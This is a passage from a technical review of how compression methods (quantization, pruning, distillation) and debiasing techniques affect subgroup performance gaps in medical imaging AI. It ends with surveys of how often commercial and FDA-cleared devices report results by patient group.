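The equalized odds gap is even more misleading for models that have collapsed. Quantizing TinyViT to 4 bits reduced its equalized odds gap on ISIC 2019 from 0.147 to 0.046 but more than doubled its accuracy gap. One possible reason is that a badly damaged model gives almost every lesion the same diagnosis. Its true and false positive rates for each disease are then nearly the same in every group, so the equalized odds gap is small. But its accuracy in each group depends on how common that diagnosis is there, so the accuracy gap can be large.

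The ISIC gaps may involve patients of unknown sex rather than reflect a difference between men and women. Woergaard and Selvan do not report accuracy for each group, so the unknown-sex group could be the best or worst. If that group had 100 test images, five more errors would lower its accuracy by 5 percentage points. They also report no error bars for the uniformly rounded models, so the increase for DeiT-Tiny is hard to judge. The lack of change at 8 bits is more convincing because it appears in all six rows.

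### More bits for the weights that a group depends on

FairQuant tries to prevent this damage by storing some weights more precisely than others. It first estimates how much each group of patients depends on each weight:

importance for a group = sum over batches of (gradient of the group's loss × weight)²

The product inside the brackets approximates how much the group's loss would change if the weight became zero. FairQuant averages these values within each filter, scales them so that every group has the same total, and then keeps each filter's highest group value. If a filter has 0.1% of the total importance for patients with light skin and 1% for patients with dark skin, FairQuant uses 1%. An average over a dataset in which 90% of patients have light skin would give 0.19%, and the filter might then receive very few bits.

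In the first version, the least important 20% of filters get 2 bits, the next 40% get 4 and the rest get 8. In the second version, the number of bits for each filter, from 4 to 8, is itself something the model learns. Both versions then train for ten more epochs (passes through the training data) with a penalty for unequal groups:

training loss = average loss + 0.5 × (highest group loss − lowest group loss)

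The table shows accuracy in the worst group. The FairQuant models use between 3.8 and 5.0 bits per weight on average.

| | 32 bits | 4 bits for all weights | FairQuant, fixed bits | FairQuant, learned bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019, DeiT-Tiny | 81.0% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| ISIC 2019, TinyViT | 82.9% | 47.6% | 82.5% | 81.1% |
| ISIC 2019, ResNet50 | 75.8% | 51.9% | 82.7% | 80.8% |
| Fitzpatrick-17k, DeiT-Tiny | 47.0% | 40.2% | 47.9% | 46.0% |
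| Fitzpatrick-17k, TinyViT | 50.0% | 2.0% | 44.5% | 48.2% |
| Fitzpatrick-17k, ResNet18 | 44.1% | 19.0% | 36.1% | 41.5% |

FairQuant recovers most of the accuracy lost to uniform 4-bit rounding, but much of the recovery may come from ten extra epochs of training that the uniformly rounded models did not get. With ResNet50, the worst-performing group scored 5 to 7 points higher under FairQuant than with the original 32-bit model. Storing the weights less precisely cannot explain this gain, and Woergaard and Selvan attribute the higher average accuracy on this model to the additional training. To isolate the benefit of using group information, they would need to train a uniform 4-bit model for the same ten epochs without the group penalty.

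Even with this advantage, FairQuant does not always bring the gap back to its 32-bit level. With DeiT-Tiny on ISIC 2019, the gap was 0.8 points at 32 bits, 2.4 with fixed bits and 4.2 with learned bits. The penalty can also cause levelling down. When Woergaard and Selvan gave it much more weight, the equalized odds gap shrank, but accuracy fell both on average and in the worst group.

### Using pruning to narrow a gap

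Some researchers have pruned models specifically to make them fairer. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *FairPrune*, score each weight by how much its removal would hurt two groups:

score = (increase in the worse-served group's loss) − β × (increase in the better-served group's loss)

The method removes the weights with the lowest scores, which matter little to the worse-served group and a great deal to the better-served one. Because the score subtracts a weight's importance to the better-served group, harm to that group counts in favour of removing the weight. The method therefore allows levelling down by design.

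Wu and colleagues tested FairPrune on skin images and used an older pruning method that ignores groups as a control. The table shows recall, which is sensitivity averaged over the diseases. On Fitzpatrick-17k, before pruning, the model performed better on patients with dark skin than on those with lighter skin.

| | Full model | Ordinary pruning | FairPrune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k, dark skin | 0.581 | 0.570 | 0.519 |
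| Fitzpatrick-17k, light skin | 0.495 | 0.494 | 0.477 |
| Gap | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.042 |
| ISIC 2019, women | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.674 |
| ISIC 2019, men | 0.684 | 0.678 | 0.675 |
| Gap | 0.049 | 0.056 | 0.001 |

FairPrune halved the gap on one dataset and almost removed it on the other, but recall fell in all four groups. The gap between men and women closed because women's recall fell by 0.059 while men's fell by only 0.009. Precision changed much less and rose slightly for both skin-tone groups.

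These results are consistent with the harm that Hooker and colleagues found, because the two kinds of pruning remove different weights. Suppose a small group B makes up 10% of patients and a large group A the rest. Removing one weight would raise the loss by 0.02 in A and 0.10 in B, and removing another would raise it by 0.06 in A and 0.03 in B. The average increase is 0.028 for the first weight and 0.057 for the second. A method that protects the average therefore removes the first weight, which mainly hurts B. With β = 0.33, FairPrune's scores are about 0.093 and 0.010, so it removes the second weight, which mainly hurts A. This leaves a smaller gap between the groups than removing the first weight would, but raises the average loss about twice as much.

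*Achieving Fairness Through Channel Pruning for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis* (Kong, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that removes whole feature maps from the last convolutional layer. It selects the maps in which images from the two groups are easiest to tell apart, removes 2% at a time and retrains the model after each round. After three rounds starting from a FairPrune model, recall on Fitzpatrick-17k was 0.576 for dark skin and 0.504 for light skin. Compared with the full model, recall rose by 0.009 for light skin, the worse-served group, and fell by 0.005 for dark skin, so there was little levelling down. On ISIC 2019, recall was lower than in the full model for both sexes.

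*Enhancing Fairness in Skin Lesion Classification for Medical Diagnosis Using Prune Learning* (Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) presents a pruning method that does not need group labels. It uses the skewness of each feature map's values to find and remove maps that respond to the skin around the lesion. A lesion usually fills a small part of the photograph, so a map that responds to it has a few high values and many low ones, while a map that responds to the surrounding skin has moderate values almost everywhere. In a VGG11 network, pruning reduced the number of weights from 128.8 million to 107.9 million and the gap in sensitivity between light and dark skin from 6.7 to 5.1 percentage points, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

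The paper does not report sensitivity for each group, so levelling down remains possible. The source of its skin tone labels is also unclear, because the paper says that ISIC 2019 includes such labels, while Wu and colleagues say that it does not. In a vision transformer, one variant of the method widened the gap from 7.4 to 10.0 points.

Paxton and colleagues also point out that Kong and colleagues' method only masks the unwanted feature maps. The computer still calculates them, so running the model takes no less computation. Narrowing a performance gap and saving computation are therefore separate results of pruning, and a hospital that wants both has to check for both.

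Fairness measured on the training data can also disappear on new data. In *Balancing Act*, Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023) pruned models that predict a person's race from a photograph and limited how much more accuracy any group could lose than the average. When they removed 92.5% of the weights, the worst-hit combination of race and gender lost 30.7 points more than the average on the training photographs without the limit, and 2.3 points more with it. On unseen photographs, the gap was 3.6 points without the limit and 3.3 with it, a difference well within the variation between training runs. They conclude that none of the methods they tested, including their own, solves the problem on unseen data.

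### Choosing among compression methods

*FairCompressAgent* (Guo and Shi, 2026) compared 40 ways of compressing one VGG-11 network trained on Fitzpatrick-17k, all of which used group information to decide which weights to change. The methods included pruning, quantization and low-rank factorisation, which replaces a large table of weights with the product of two narrow ones. Replacing a 4,096-by-4,096 table with two of 4,096 by 512, for example, reduces the number of weights from 16.8 million to 4.2 million. *FairLRF* (2025) introduced the group-guided version of low-rank factorisation and reports that, on two datasets, it balanced accuracy and fairness better than earlier fairness-oriented compression methods.

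Guo and Shi accepted a compressed model if its precision fell by no more than one percentage point and its sensitivity gap was no larger than the full model's.

| | Acceptable settings |
|---|---|
| Pruning | 0 of 8 |
| Quantization | 0 of 8 |
| Low-rank factorisation | 5 of 8 |
| Pruning, then quantization | 3 of 8 |
| Low-rank factorisation, then quantization | 2 of 8 |

The best low-rank model needed 60% less storage. On test images not used to choose it, its precision was 0.536, compared with 0.528 for the full model, and its gap measure was 0.256, compared with 0.265. These differences are small, and Guo and Shi give no confidence intervals. All 40 models also came from the same trained network and had only two epochs of retraining. Oddly, pruning and quantization each failed in every setting when used alone but sometimes passed when combined, which suggests that chance decided some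 of the results. The pruned and quantized models were still stored at full size, so they saved no memory in this experiment.

Outside medicine, several comparisons suggest that pruning is riskier than quantization. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) tested all three kinds of compression on speech recognition. Pruning widened differences between groups of speakers, distillation narrowed most differences between accents, and quantization fell in between. One proposed reason is that pruning tends to remove the weights used for rare kinds of speech, while quantization changes all weights in a similar way. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites two studies of language models that also found pruning riskier, but calls the general effect of compression on bias an open question.

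The degree of compression probably matters as much as the method. In the skin lesion experiments, quantization barely changed the gaps at 8 bits but changed them substantially at 4 bits, while Wu and colleagues' ordinary pruning changed them by at most 0.010 when it removed 35% or 50% of the weights.

### Distillation and temperature

In distillation, the small model is called the student and the large one the teacher. Builders can soften the teacher's probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T. If z is the teacher's raw score for each possible diagnosis,

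probability of a diagnosis = e^(z/T) ÷ sum of e^(z/T) over all diagnoses

Suppose the teacher gives "healthy" a score of 0 for two patients and "sick" a score of 4 for one and 6 for the other. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities of disease are 0.98 and 0.998, so the student learns almost nothing about the difference between a clear case and a very clear one. The probabilities are 0.73 and 0.82 at a temperature of 4, and 0.52 and 0.54 at 40, where nearly all the information is lost.

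Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, used photographs of celebrities to test how distillation affects group gaps. The teacher was a ResNet-50 that recognised smiles, and the student was a ResNet-18. The table gives the equalized odds difference between people labelled young and everyone else, averaged over five training runs.

| | Accuracy | Equalized odds difference |
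|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 93.1% | 4.7 points |
| Small model trained alone | 92.0% | 6.1 |
| Student, temperature 1 | 92.1% | 6.0 |
| Student, temperature 5 | 92.3% | 5.4 |
| Student, temperature 10 | 92.6% | 5.0 |

The gap shrank as the temperature rose to 10, and accuracy did not fall. The improvement did not continue at temperatures of 20 to 40, because the teacher's probabilities had become almost equal. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou found the same pattern up to a temperature of about 10 in a model that detects hate speech in text.

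Distilling a small model at a temperature of 10 gives it a narrower subgroup gap than training it alone. The gap is still slightly wider than the teacher's, at 5.0 points compared with 4.7.

The student can also inherit the teacher's weaknesses. In a separate test on 1,000 object classes, a ResNet-50 teacher and its student differed significantly in relative accuracy on 314 classes at a temperature of 2, but on only 86 at a temperature of 10. A higher temperature makes the student's errors more like the teacher's. If a teacher misses many embolisms in young patients, a student that imitates it closely will probably miss them too. The experiments on faces and text cannot show how large this effect would be in medical images.

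### What carries over to models that also use patient records

None of the compression experiments described here measured subgroup gaps in a model that combines images with tabular data. The closest is the distilled skin lesion model from the benchmarks section, which has no subgroup results. The image-only results show that a compressed model that keeps its average accuracy has not necessarily kept its accuracy for every group. We cannot safely assume that a fused model will have the same gaps as its image encoder, or that 8-bit quantization will be harmless.

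Compression can lower the image scores of two patients equally but cause the model to miss disease in only one of them. Suppose a model averages an image score and a record score, and flags disease when the average is above 0.5. Compression lowers the image score of two sick patients from 0.85 to 0.75. An image-only model with the same threshold would still flag both. In the fused model, the average for an 80-year-old with a record score of 0.6 falls from 0.725 to 0.675, which is still above the threshold. The average for a 30-year-old with a record score of 0.2 falls from 0.525 to 0.475, and the model misses the disease because the low record score made detection depend on a high image score.

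The record could also offset some of the damage. Averaging the image and record scores halves any change in the image score, so a patient whose record strongly suggests the disease is less likely to be missed than with the image alone. In models that use feature modulation, compression might also affect the small network that turns the record into scales and shifts. An error in one scale would change a whole feature map, and the error could differ between patients with different records. Builders can find out which effect dominates by compressing the complete fused model and testing it in each group.

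## Trials of methods meant to narrow the gaps

Researchers trying to narrow subgroup gaps disagree about how a model should handle a patient's age, sex, race or skin type. Some remove traces of these attributes from the image features, while others give the attributes to the model as clinical context.

Removing the attributes is meant to prevent the shortcut problem described in the theory section, in which a model that recognises a patient's group can learn one hospital's diagnostic errors or referral patterns and apply them to later patients. But some of the attributes' links with disease are real, which is a reason to use them. Xu and colleagues note that skin type, for example, reflects the skin's sensitivity to ultraviolet light, and that doctors routinely take such context into account.

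### Removing attributes from the image features

Leaving race out of the patient record, as in the heart failure experiment, does not remove it from the image. Adversarial debiasing therefore adds a second network, the adversary, which tries to predict the patient's group from the image features. Training alternates between two steps. First the adversary adjusts its weights to predict the group better. Then the image encoder adjusts its weights to improve the diagnosis and mislead the adversary, by minimising

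loss = diagnosis error − α × adversary's error

Suppose the adversary assigns a probability of 0.9 to a patient's true sex, which is an error of 0.11 on the usual logarithmic scale. If the encoder removes all information about sex, the probability falls to 0.5 and the error rises to 0.69. With α = 1, this lowers the encoder's total loss even if the diagnosis error rises by 0.5. A large α can therefore make the encoder discard features that reveal both the disease and the patient's sex.

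Disentanglement uses one network to predict the attributes and another to make the diagnosis, and penalises overlap between their features. Gao, Hao and Zhou (2024), in *FairREAD*, find the main directions in which the attribute features vary across patients, then measure how much of each diagnostic feature lies along them:

overlap = (length along the attribute directions)² ÷ (total length)²

A feature with a length of 3 along these directions and 4 at right angles to them has an overlap of 9/25, or 36%. Training pushes this overlap towards zero. Both methods need group labels and extra networks during training. The builders can then discard the extra networks, so the finished model needs no group labels and takes no more computation to run.

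Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 image-only models on chest radiographs from MIMIC-CXR. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts that the model missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Adversarial debiasing and a method that concentrates training on the group with the largest error both closed this gap at a similar AUROC. However, among models that predict "no finding", those with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration (a correlation of −0.85) and lower average precision.

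Complete removal can even create a gap. If the features have the same distribution in two groups, a model with a shared threshold must flag the same share of each. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, cite a bound that follows from this:

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |prevalence in A − prevalence in B|

Suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B have a disease, and the model flags 45% of each group. Even with perfect images, the model must miss at least a quarter of the sick patients in A and falsely flag at least about 21% of the healthy patients in B.

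Parikh and colleagues also tested a milder method, which makes the features alike only among patients with the same diagnosis. This lets the model flag more patients in the group with more disease. The table compares both methods on a Dutch census dataset and on chest radiographs showing fluid in the lungs (oedema). In both datasets, the researchers first removed half of the positive cases from the group with fewer of them, to enlarge the difference in prevalence.

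| | AUROC | Equalized odds difference | Gap in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, ordinary training | 0.90 | 5 points | 27 points |
| Census, removal across all people | 0.71 | 31 | 63 |
| Census, removal within each outcome | 0.89 | 3 | 34 |
| Radiographs, ordinary training | 0.84 | 10 | 8 |
| Radiographs, removal across all patients | 0.83 | 5 | 16 |
| Radiographs, removal within each diagnosis | 0.83 | 2 | 13 |

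The census results fit the theory, but on radiographs even attempted full removal halved the equalized odds difference. One reason may be that the removal was incomplete. A separate classifier could still predict sex from the radiograph features with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.52 for predicting the group from the census features. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier successes of debiasing may also have come from partial removal, which limits shortcuts while keeping some of the information linked to the group.

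Removal within each diagnosis produced the smaller equalized odds difference on both datasets, but it can hide differences in severity. If sick women typically arrive with more advanced disease than sick men, making the two groups' features alike means the same features no longer indicate the same severity in both sexes.

Shoby, Palmer and Kurian (2026), in *Neuron Incidence Redistribution for Fairness in Medical Image Classification*, try to weaken shortcuts without using group labels, even in training. In an image-only model, they found that the features most active in images of disease were also more active in images of older and male patients, whether or not they were sick. Their method averages each feature over the training images, giving more weight to images the model predicts are diseased, and penalises large differences between these averages. This spreads the evidence over more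 features and adds almost no computation.

On images of skin lesions, the sensitivity gap between age groups fell from 10.8 to 0.9 points, the gap between the sexes fell from 12.0 to 0.7, and AUROC rose slightly. On retinal scans, AUROC fell from 0.847 to 0.817, and the sex gap in false positive rates grew from 2.2 to 4.8 points. Shoby and colleagues report gaps but not each group's sensitivity, so the sensitivity gaps may have narrowed because the group with higher sensitivity got worse. They also split the skin dataset by image, so pictures of one lesion may be in both the training and test sets.

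### Using attributes to adjust the network

HyperAdapt, the method of Xu and colleagues, gives each patient a slightly different image encoder. A small network first turns the patient's attributes into a short list of numbers. From this list it produces two narrow tables, A and B, for each layer it adjusts. In a fully connected layer with frozen weights W, the patient's own weights are

W_patient = W + A × B

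A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has about a million weights. If table A has four columns and table B has four rows, the small network needs to produce only 8,192 numbers to adjust all of them. In convolutional layers, the product of the two tables rescales the filters instead. For example, a value of 0.2 makes a filter's weights a fifth larger. Feature modulation rescales the filters' output without changing the filters themselves.

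The adjustment has to stay small to improve accuracy. When Xu and colleagues generated every weight directly, the added network needed 184 million parameters and accuracy on Fitzpatrick-17k was 0.518, slightly below the image-only model's 0.522. The compact version, which also shares tables between layers, reached 0.563 with 2.5 million parameters. Widening the tables from four columns to 16 lowered accuracy to 0.520, probably because the network began to overfit the training data.

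On PAD-UFES-20 with a ResNet-50 encoder, HyperAdapt's recall was 0.625, 4.1 percentage points above DAFT, the best competing method on that measure. Its F1 was 0.644, 4.4 points above GroupAdapt, which gives each group its own parameters. With the stronger Swin-T encoder, HyperAdapt's lead over the best competing method shrank to 0.7 points in recall and 2.1 in F1, so some of the benefit may come from compensating for a weak image encoder.

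F1 rose for both skin-type groups on Fitzpatrick-17k, by 3.5% for light skin and 4.9% for dark skin. Xu and colleagues describe the improvements on the other two datasets as more evenly distributed than those of rival methods, but they show the changes by group only in a chart, without giving values in the text. A small loss in one group is therefore still possible. Suriyakumar and colleagues found such losses in their sleep apnoea data when models used attributes.

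The added parameters number about a tenth of those in a ResNet-50. A hospital must also supply the attributes each time it uses the model, and the computer must prepare new weights for each patient.

### Removing the attributes and adding them back

FairREAD combines the two approaches. Gao and colleagues first train an image encoder with the overlap penalties, and later add an adversary to keep the attributes out of its features. Then they add age, sex and race back through a separate path:

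new features = z × P₂(s × P₁(z) + m)

z is the list of cleaned image features. P₁ shortens the list, P₂ restores its length, and a small network computes the scale s and the shift m from the three attributes. The aim is to keep useful medical context while discarding accidental links in the image. Finally, each of the eight combinations of two age bands, two sexes and two race categories gets its own threshold, at which sensitivity and specificity are as close to each other as possible in the training data.

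Gao and colleagues compared this design with five others on radiographs from Stanford's CheXpert dataset. They gave every design separate thresholds for the eight groups. The table shows the average results across four findings.

| | AUROC | AUROC gap | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.819 | 0.096 | 16.8 points |
| Disentanglement (FCRO) | 0.788 | 0.092 | 16.2 |
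| Adversary on image features (LNTL) | 0.791 | 0.094 | 15.4 |
| Adversary on the final score (AL) | 0.820 | 0.086 | 17.3 |
| Separate normalisation per group (FairAdaBN) | 0.826 | 0.091 | 14.1 |
| FairREAD | 0.839 | 0.076 | 12.9 |

In this direct comparison, designs that use the attributes performed better than those that remove them. Removing attributes from the image features lowered AUROC by about 0.03 and barely changed the gaps. However, Gao and colleagues had dropped some images to enlarge the differences in disease rates between groups. If the test images share these differences, the attributes were more informative than they would be in ordinary patients. The averages also don't show whether any of the eight groups lost accuracy.

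FairREAD needs extra networks during training and a few additional layers when it is used. It also needs every patient's age, sex and race when it is used, both to adjust the features and to choose the threshold.

### Balancing inputs and groups during training

Developers can also use group labels to guide training without giving them to the finished model. MultiFair, by Zubair and colleagues, does this for models with two inputs. Its main test uses the FairVision dataset, where both inputs are images of the eye: a laser scan of the retina's surface and a three-dimensional scan of its layers. None of MultiFair's tests use tabular data.

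MultiFair first measures how much the AUROC of each input's own classifier has changed since the previous step. It then multiplies the correction to each encoder by

input factor = 1.2 × change for the other input ÷ total change for both

If one input's AUROC changes by 0.03 and the other's by 0.01, their factors are 0.3 and 0.9, so the slower encoder receives a larger share of its correction. A second factor depends on the groups:

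group factor = 1 + δ × (average AUROC − group's AUROC) ÷ τ

Zubair and colleagues set δ to 0.4 and τ to 0.04 for sex. If AUROC is 0.82 for women and 0.86 for men, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8. MultiFair averages these factors over the patients in each training batch. A batch that is three-quarters women gets a factor of 1.1, while an evenly mixed batch gets 1.0, which adds no correction. A separate penalty on AUROC differences also acts in mixed batches. The factor and the penalty apply only while the gap between the best and worst group is at least τ.

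The table shows sensitivity at 90% specificity, averaged over six training runs. CGGM balances the inputs but ignores the groups.

| | Features simply joined | CGGM | MultiFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 62.1% | 69.2% | 68.4% |
| Women | 56.6% | 62.5% | 65.2% |
| Asian patients | 61.2% | 68.6% | 66.8% |
| Black patients | 62.5% | 67.1% | 67.7% |
| White patients | 58.0% | 64.7% | 66.0% |

MultiFair did better for every group than simply joining the features. Compared with CGGM, it scored 0.8 points lower for men and 1.9 points lower for Asian patients, but higher for the other groups. Zubair and colleagues report gaps of 3.10% by sex and 1.68% by race, although their averages for men and women differ by 3.22 points. The 95% intervals run from 1.8 to 5.8 points for sex and from 0.8 to 4.6 for race. Their midpoints, 3.8 and 2.7, suggest that a single trained model typically has larger gaps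 than those reported.

At a shared threshold of 0.5, MultiFair helped much less. Its equalized odds difference by race was 14.5 points, compared with 15.4 when the features were simply joined. Zubair and colleagues explain that the method aims to equalise AUROC, not error rates at a threshold.

Using the group correction without balancing the inputs gave an AUROC of about 0.77 for both sexes, compared with 0.84 for men and 0.82 for women when the features were simply joined. The gap closed, but the model did worse for both sexes, which is known as levelling down.

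Training with MultiFair took 273 seconds per pass through the data and 31 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 189 seconds and 4 gigabytes for simple joining. The finished model requires no extra computation and no group labels when it is used. However, Zubair and colleagues train separate models for sex and for race, so a hospital that wants to narrow both gaps has to choose between the two models.

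*Fair Distillation* describes a simpler method for image-only models. The method trains a shared encoder, freezes it, and then trains one classifier per group as a teacher. A single student classifier learns to imitate the teacher that matches each training patient's group. The student receives only the image, so it needs no group labels after training and runs as fast as an ordinary model. The paper reports higher accuracy than earlier methods, both overall and within groups, but a teacher for a small group still has few patients to learn from.

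### Whether a narrower gap carries over to another hospital

Yang and colleagues tested their Boston models on radiographs from five other datasets. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston generally had a higher AUROC elsewhere, but a smaller gap in Boston did not reliably mean a smaller gap elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs, the correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98 for age groups. For collapsed lungs, the correlation was −0.50 for groups defined by sex and race, so the models with the smallest gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. The correlation was negative for five of 16 combinations of finding and attribute, and weakly positive for three.

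Moving a model to a new site can widen a gap by harming one group more than another. For example, Yang and colleagues moved a "no finding" model from Stanford to Boston. The share of sick patients it declared healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points among women and 0.8 among men, so the gap grew from close to zero to 3.2 points.

Removing information about the patient's group from a model's features worked best on average in these external tests. Yang and colleagues used only the Boston data to choose models in several ways, then tested them on 42 combinations of dataset, finding and attribute. Choosing the model whose features revealed least about the patient's group led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, adversarial debiasing had the smallest average gap. The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, are far too small for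 42 comparisons and probably come from comparing repeated resamples, so the ranking is less certain than these values suggest.

Two later papers help explain these results. Parikh and colleagues prove that features matched between groups across all patients no longer match when disease prevalence changes in one group. Features matched within each diagnosis still match, provided that the disease looks the same as before. In a test on tabular data, they trained models with equal prevalence in both groups and then made prevalence increasingly unequal. The equalized odds difference stayed between 3 and 5 points when features were matched within each outcome.

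Gao and colleagues tested their Stanford models for enlarged hearts on radiographs from Boston.

| Equalized odds difference | Stanford | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.6 points | 47.1 points |
| Disentanglement (FCRO) | 13.3 | 39.5 |
| Adversary on image features (LNTL) | 15.2 | 35.9 |
| Adversary on the final score (AL) | 14.3 | 38.0 |
| Separate normalisation per group (FairAdaBN) | 14.0 | 53.6 |
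| FairREAD | 11.3 | 37.8 |

In Boston, four of the five alternatives still had a smaller gap than ordinary training, but no gap stayed small, and FairREAD's more than tripled. A removal method had the smallest gap there, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding, but its AUROC was 0.772, compared with 0.790 for FairREAD. FairAdaBN, which uses the attributes, had a smaller gap than ordinary training in Stanford but a larger one in Boston, and its AUROC fell from 0.877 in Stanford to 0.659 in Boston.

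FairREAD's AUROC gap grew from 0.073 to 0.113, much less than its equalized odds difference did. Much of the increase in the equalized odds difference may therefore come from the eight thresholds, which Gao and colleagues had fitted to Stanford patients. Fitting new thresholds in Boston might reverse part of that increase.

### A separate threshold for each group

Changing the threshold for each group takes the least computation of the remedies because it requires no retraining, but the hospital must know each patient's group when it uses the model. It works best when a model ranks patients equally well in every group but gives one group higher scores overall.

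The theory section gave an example of a model that averages an image score with a record score. A shared threshold of 0.5 gave a sensitivity of 75% in group A and 37.5% in group B. Thresholds of 0.55 for A and 0.40 for B would make sensitivity 62.5% and the false positive rate 37.5% in both groups. The model would detect 60 more sick patients in B and 60 fewer in A. It would also raise 140 more false alarms in B and 40 fewer in A, so total errors would rise from about 500 to 600. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm missed cases and false alarms cause.

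Adjusting one threshold for everybody does much less. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of hospital early-warning systems that do not use images, describes this as a weak way to improve fairness. The study also found that two of six implementations of after-the-fact remedies directed corrections to the group already better off, because they treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. A hospital should therefore check which group a correction helps before installing it.

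Gao and colleagues provide some evidence on giving each group its own threshold in image models. FairREAD's equalized odds difference was 37.7 points when all eight groups shared a threshold of 0.5 and 12.9 points when each had its own. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of separate thresholds, because at 0.5 the model classified almost every patient as healthy. A shared threshold chosen on validation data would be a better baseline.

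Setting a separate threshold for each group cannot improve how well a model ranks patients within a group, so it would not help the young patients in the INSPECT audit. The auditors tried adversarial debiasing for them instead.

When a model ranks patients more accurately in one group than in another, separate thresholds can equalise sensitivity but usually not the false positive rate too. For example, at a false positive rate of 20%, a model might detect 90% of the disease in one group and 70% in another. To give both groups the same sensitivity and false positive rate, the builders would have to make the model worse for the first group. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the best rules for equalising both rates involve chance. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) describes a tool that switches between thresholds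 at random to do this. Two patients in the same group with the same score could then receive different results, which would be hard to justify to a patient whose disease was missed.

Small groups also make thresholds unreliable. If developers choose a threshold that detects 80% of 20 sick patients, the standard error of that 80% is 9 percentage points. Gao and colleagues combined all non-White patients into one category partly for this reason. Their data included only 31 images from Native American patients.

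The main ethical objection to separate thresholds is that two patients with the same score can receive different decisions because of their race or sex. If the scores are accurate risk estimates, Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument for a single threshold applies, because separate thresholds would withhold follow-up from some patients at higher risk than others who receive it. But if the scores underestimate one group's risk, a lower threshold for that group corrects the error. Recalibrating the scores would also correct it and keep a single threshold, though it would still use the patient's group.

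Separate thresholds also raise a legal problem. Anti-discrimination law in the United States and the European Union distinguishes between treating people differently because of a protected attribute and applying one rule that affects groups unequally. Thresholds based on race or sex explicitly do the first, and whether a medical reason justifies them depends on the country and the attribute. Removing these attributes from a model's features does not fully avoid the problem. Parikh and colleagues point out that if a disease looks different in two groups, a model can make the groups' features alike only by treating similar patients from different groups differently.

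Hospitals can sometimes base thresholds on how the image was taken instead of on the patient's demographic group. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by William Lotter, who narrowed a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting separate thresholds for different radiograph views. This method doesn't require a record of the patient's race, but it is unlikely to close the whole gap. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients at the same hospital whose images were taken from the same view, false positive rates still differed significantly by race in 102 of their 117 chest models.

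## Surveys of how often subgroup results are reported

A hospital needs to know how a model performs in each group of patients before it can set separate thresholds or reject the model. For most commercial diagnostic AI, neither the makers nor outside researchers have published results by group. Several teams have counted how often papers and regulators' documents include them. The main counts cover AI products in general, with no separate figure for models that combine images with patient records.

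### Published tests of commercial products

The most detailed count covers radiology and led to news reports in September 2026 that demographic reporting for medical AI remains inadequate. For *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) searched PubMed and a register of products sold in Europe, and found 545 peer-reviewed studies that had tested 252 commercial products on patients. They counted a study as giving subgroup results if it reported a numerical performance measure for at least two groups.

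| Studies, out of 545 | Number of patients per group | Performance per group | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, age or race/ethnicity | 392 | 83 | 77 |
| Sex | 366 | 62 | 59 |
| Age | 79 | 67 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 9 | 8 |

The 77 studies with both kinds of information make up 14% of the total and cover 52 of the 252 products. For sex, a fairer total is 453 studies, because the other 92 tested products for organs such as the breast or prostate. Of those 453, only 13% reported both the number of men and women and the results for each. Of the 67 studies that reported results by age, 27 left out the number of patients in each group, so readers can't calculate how uncertain those results are.

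These figures probably overstate how many studies contain a sound subgroup evaluation, since a study counted even if it gave no confidence intervals. The results are also concentrated on a few products. One chest radiograph product, Lunit Insight CXR, accounted for 16 of the 83 studies that reported subgroup performance, while 135 products had only one study of any kind. Subgroup results appeared in 30% of chest radiograph studies but only 8% of MRI studies.

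Walston and colleagues estimate that the odds of a study including subgroup results rose by 3.9% per publication year, with a 95% interval from a fall of 4.1% to a rise of 12.7%. Over ten years, that interval runs from a fall of about a third in the odds to more than a tripling, so the estimate is less certain than their conclusion that subgroup results have not become more common. They also found no link between company sponsorship and the inclusion of subgroup results, but that interval was wide too, from about half the odds to nearly double.

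Papers often don't even report patients' demographics. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* examined papers published from 2020 to 2023 in highly cited eye journals. About 41% of them did not report sex or gender, and about 64% did not report race, ethnicity or ancestry.

### Devices authorised in the United States and Japan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind its decision for most of them. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read these summaries for 691 devices cleared between 1995 and July 2023. They found performance by subgroup for 60 devices (8.7%),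 including results by sex for 49 (7.1%), by age for 37 (5.4%) and by race or ethnicity for 17 (2.5%).

Many summaries contain no performance figures, which is part of the problem. Only 24% gave a sensitivity and 6% an AUROC. Reporting has improved, with Lin and colleagues finding subgroup results for 2.5% of the devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% of those cleared later. Walston and colleagues looked at journal papers, where the share may have changed differently, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

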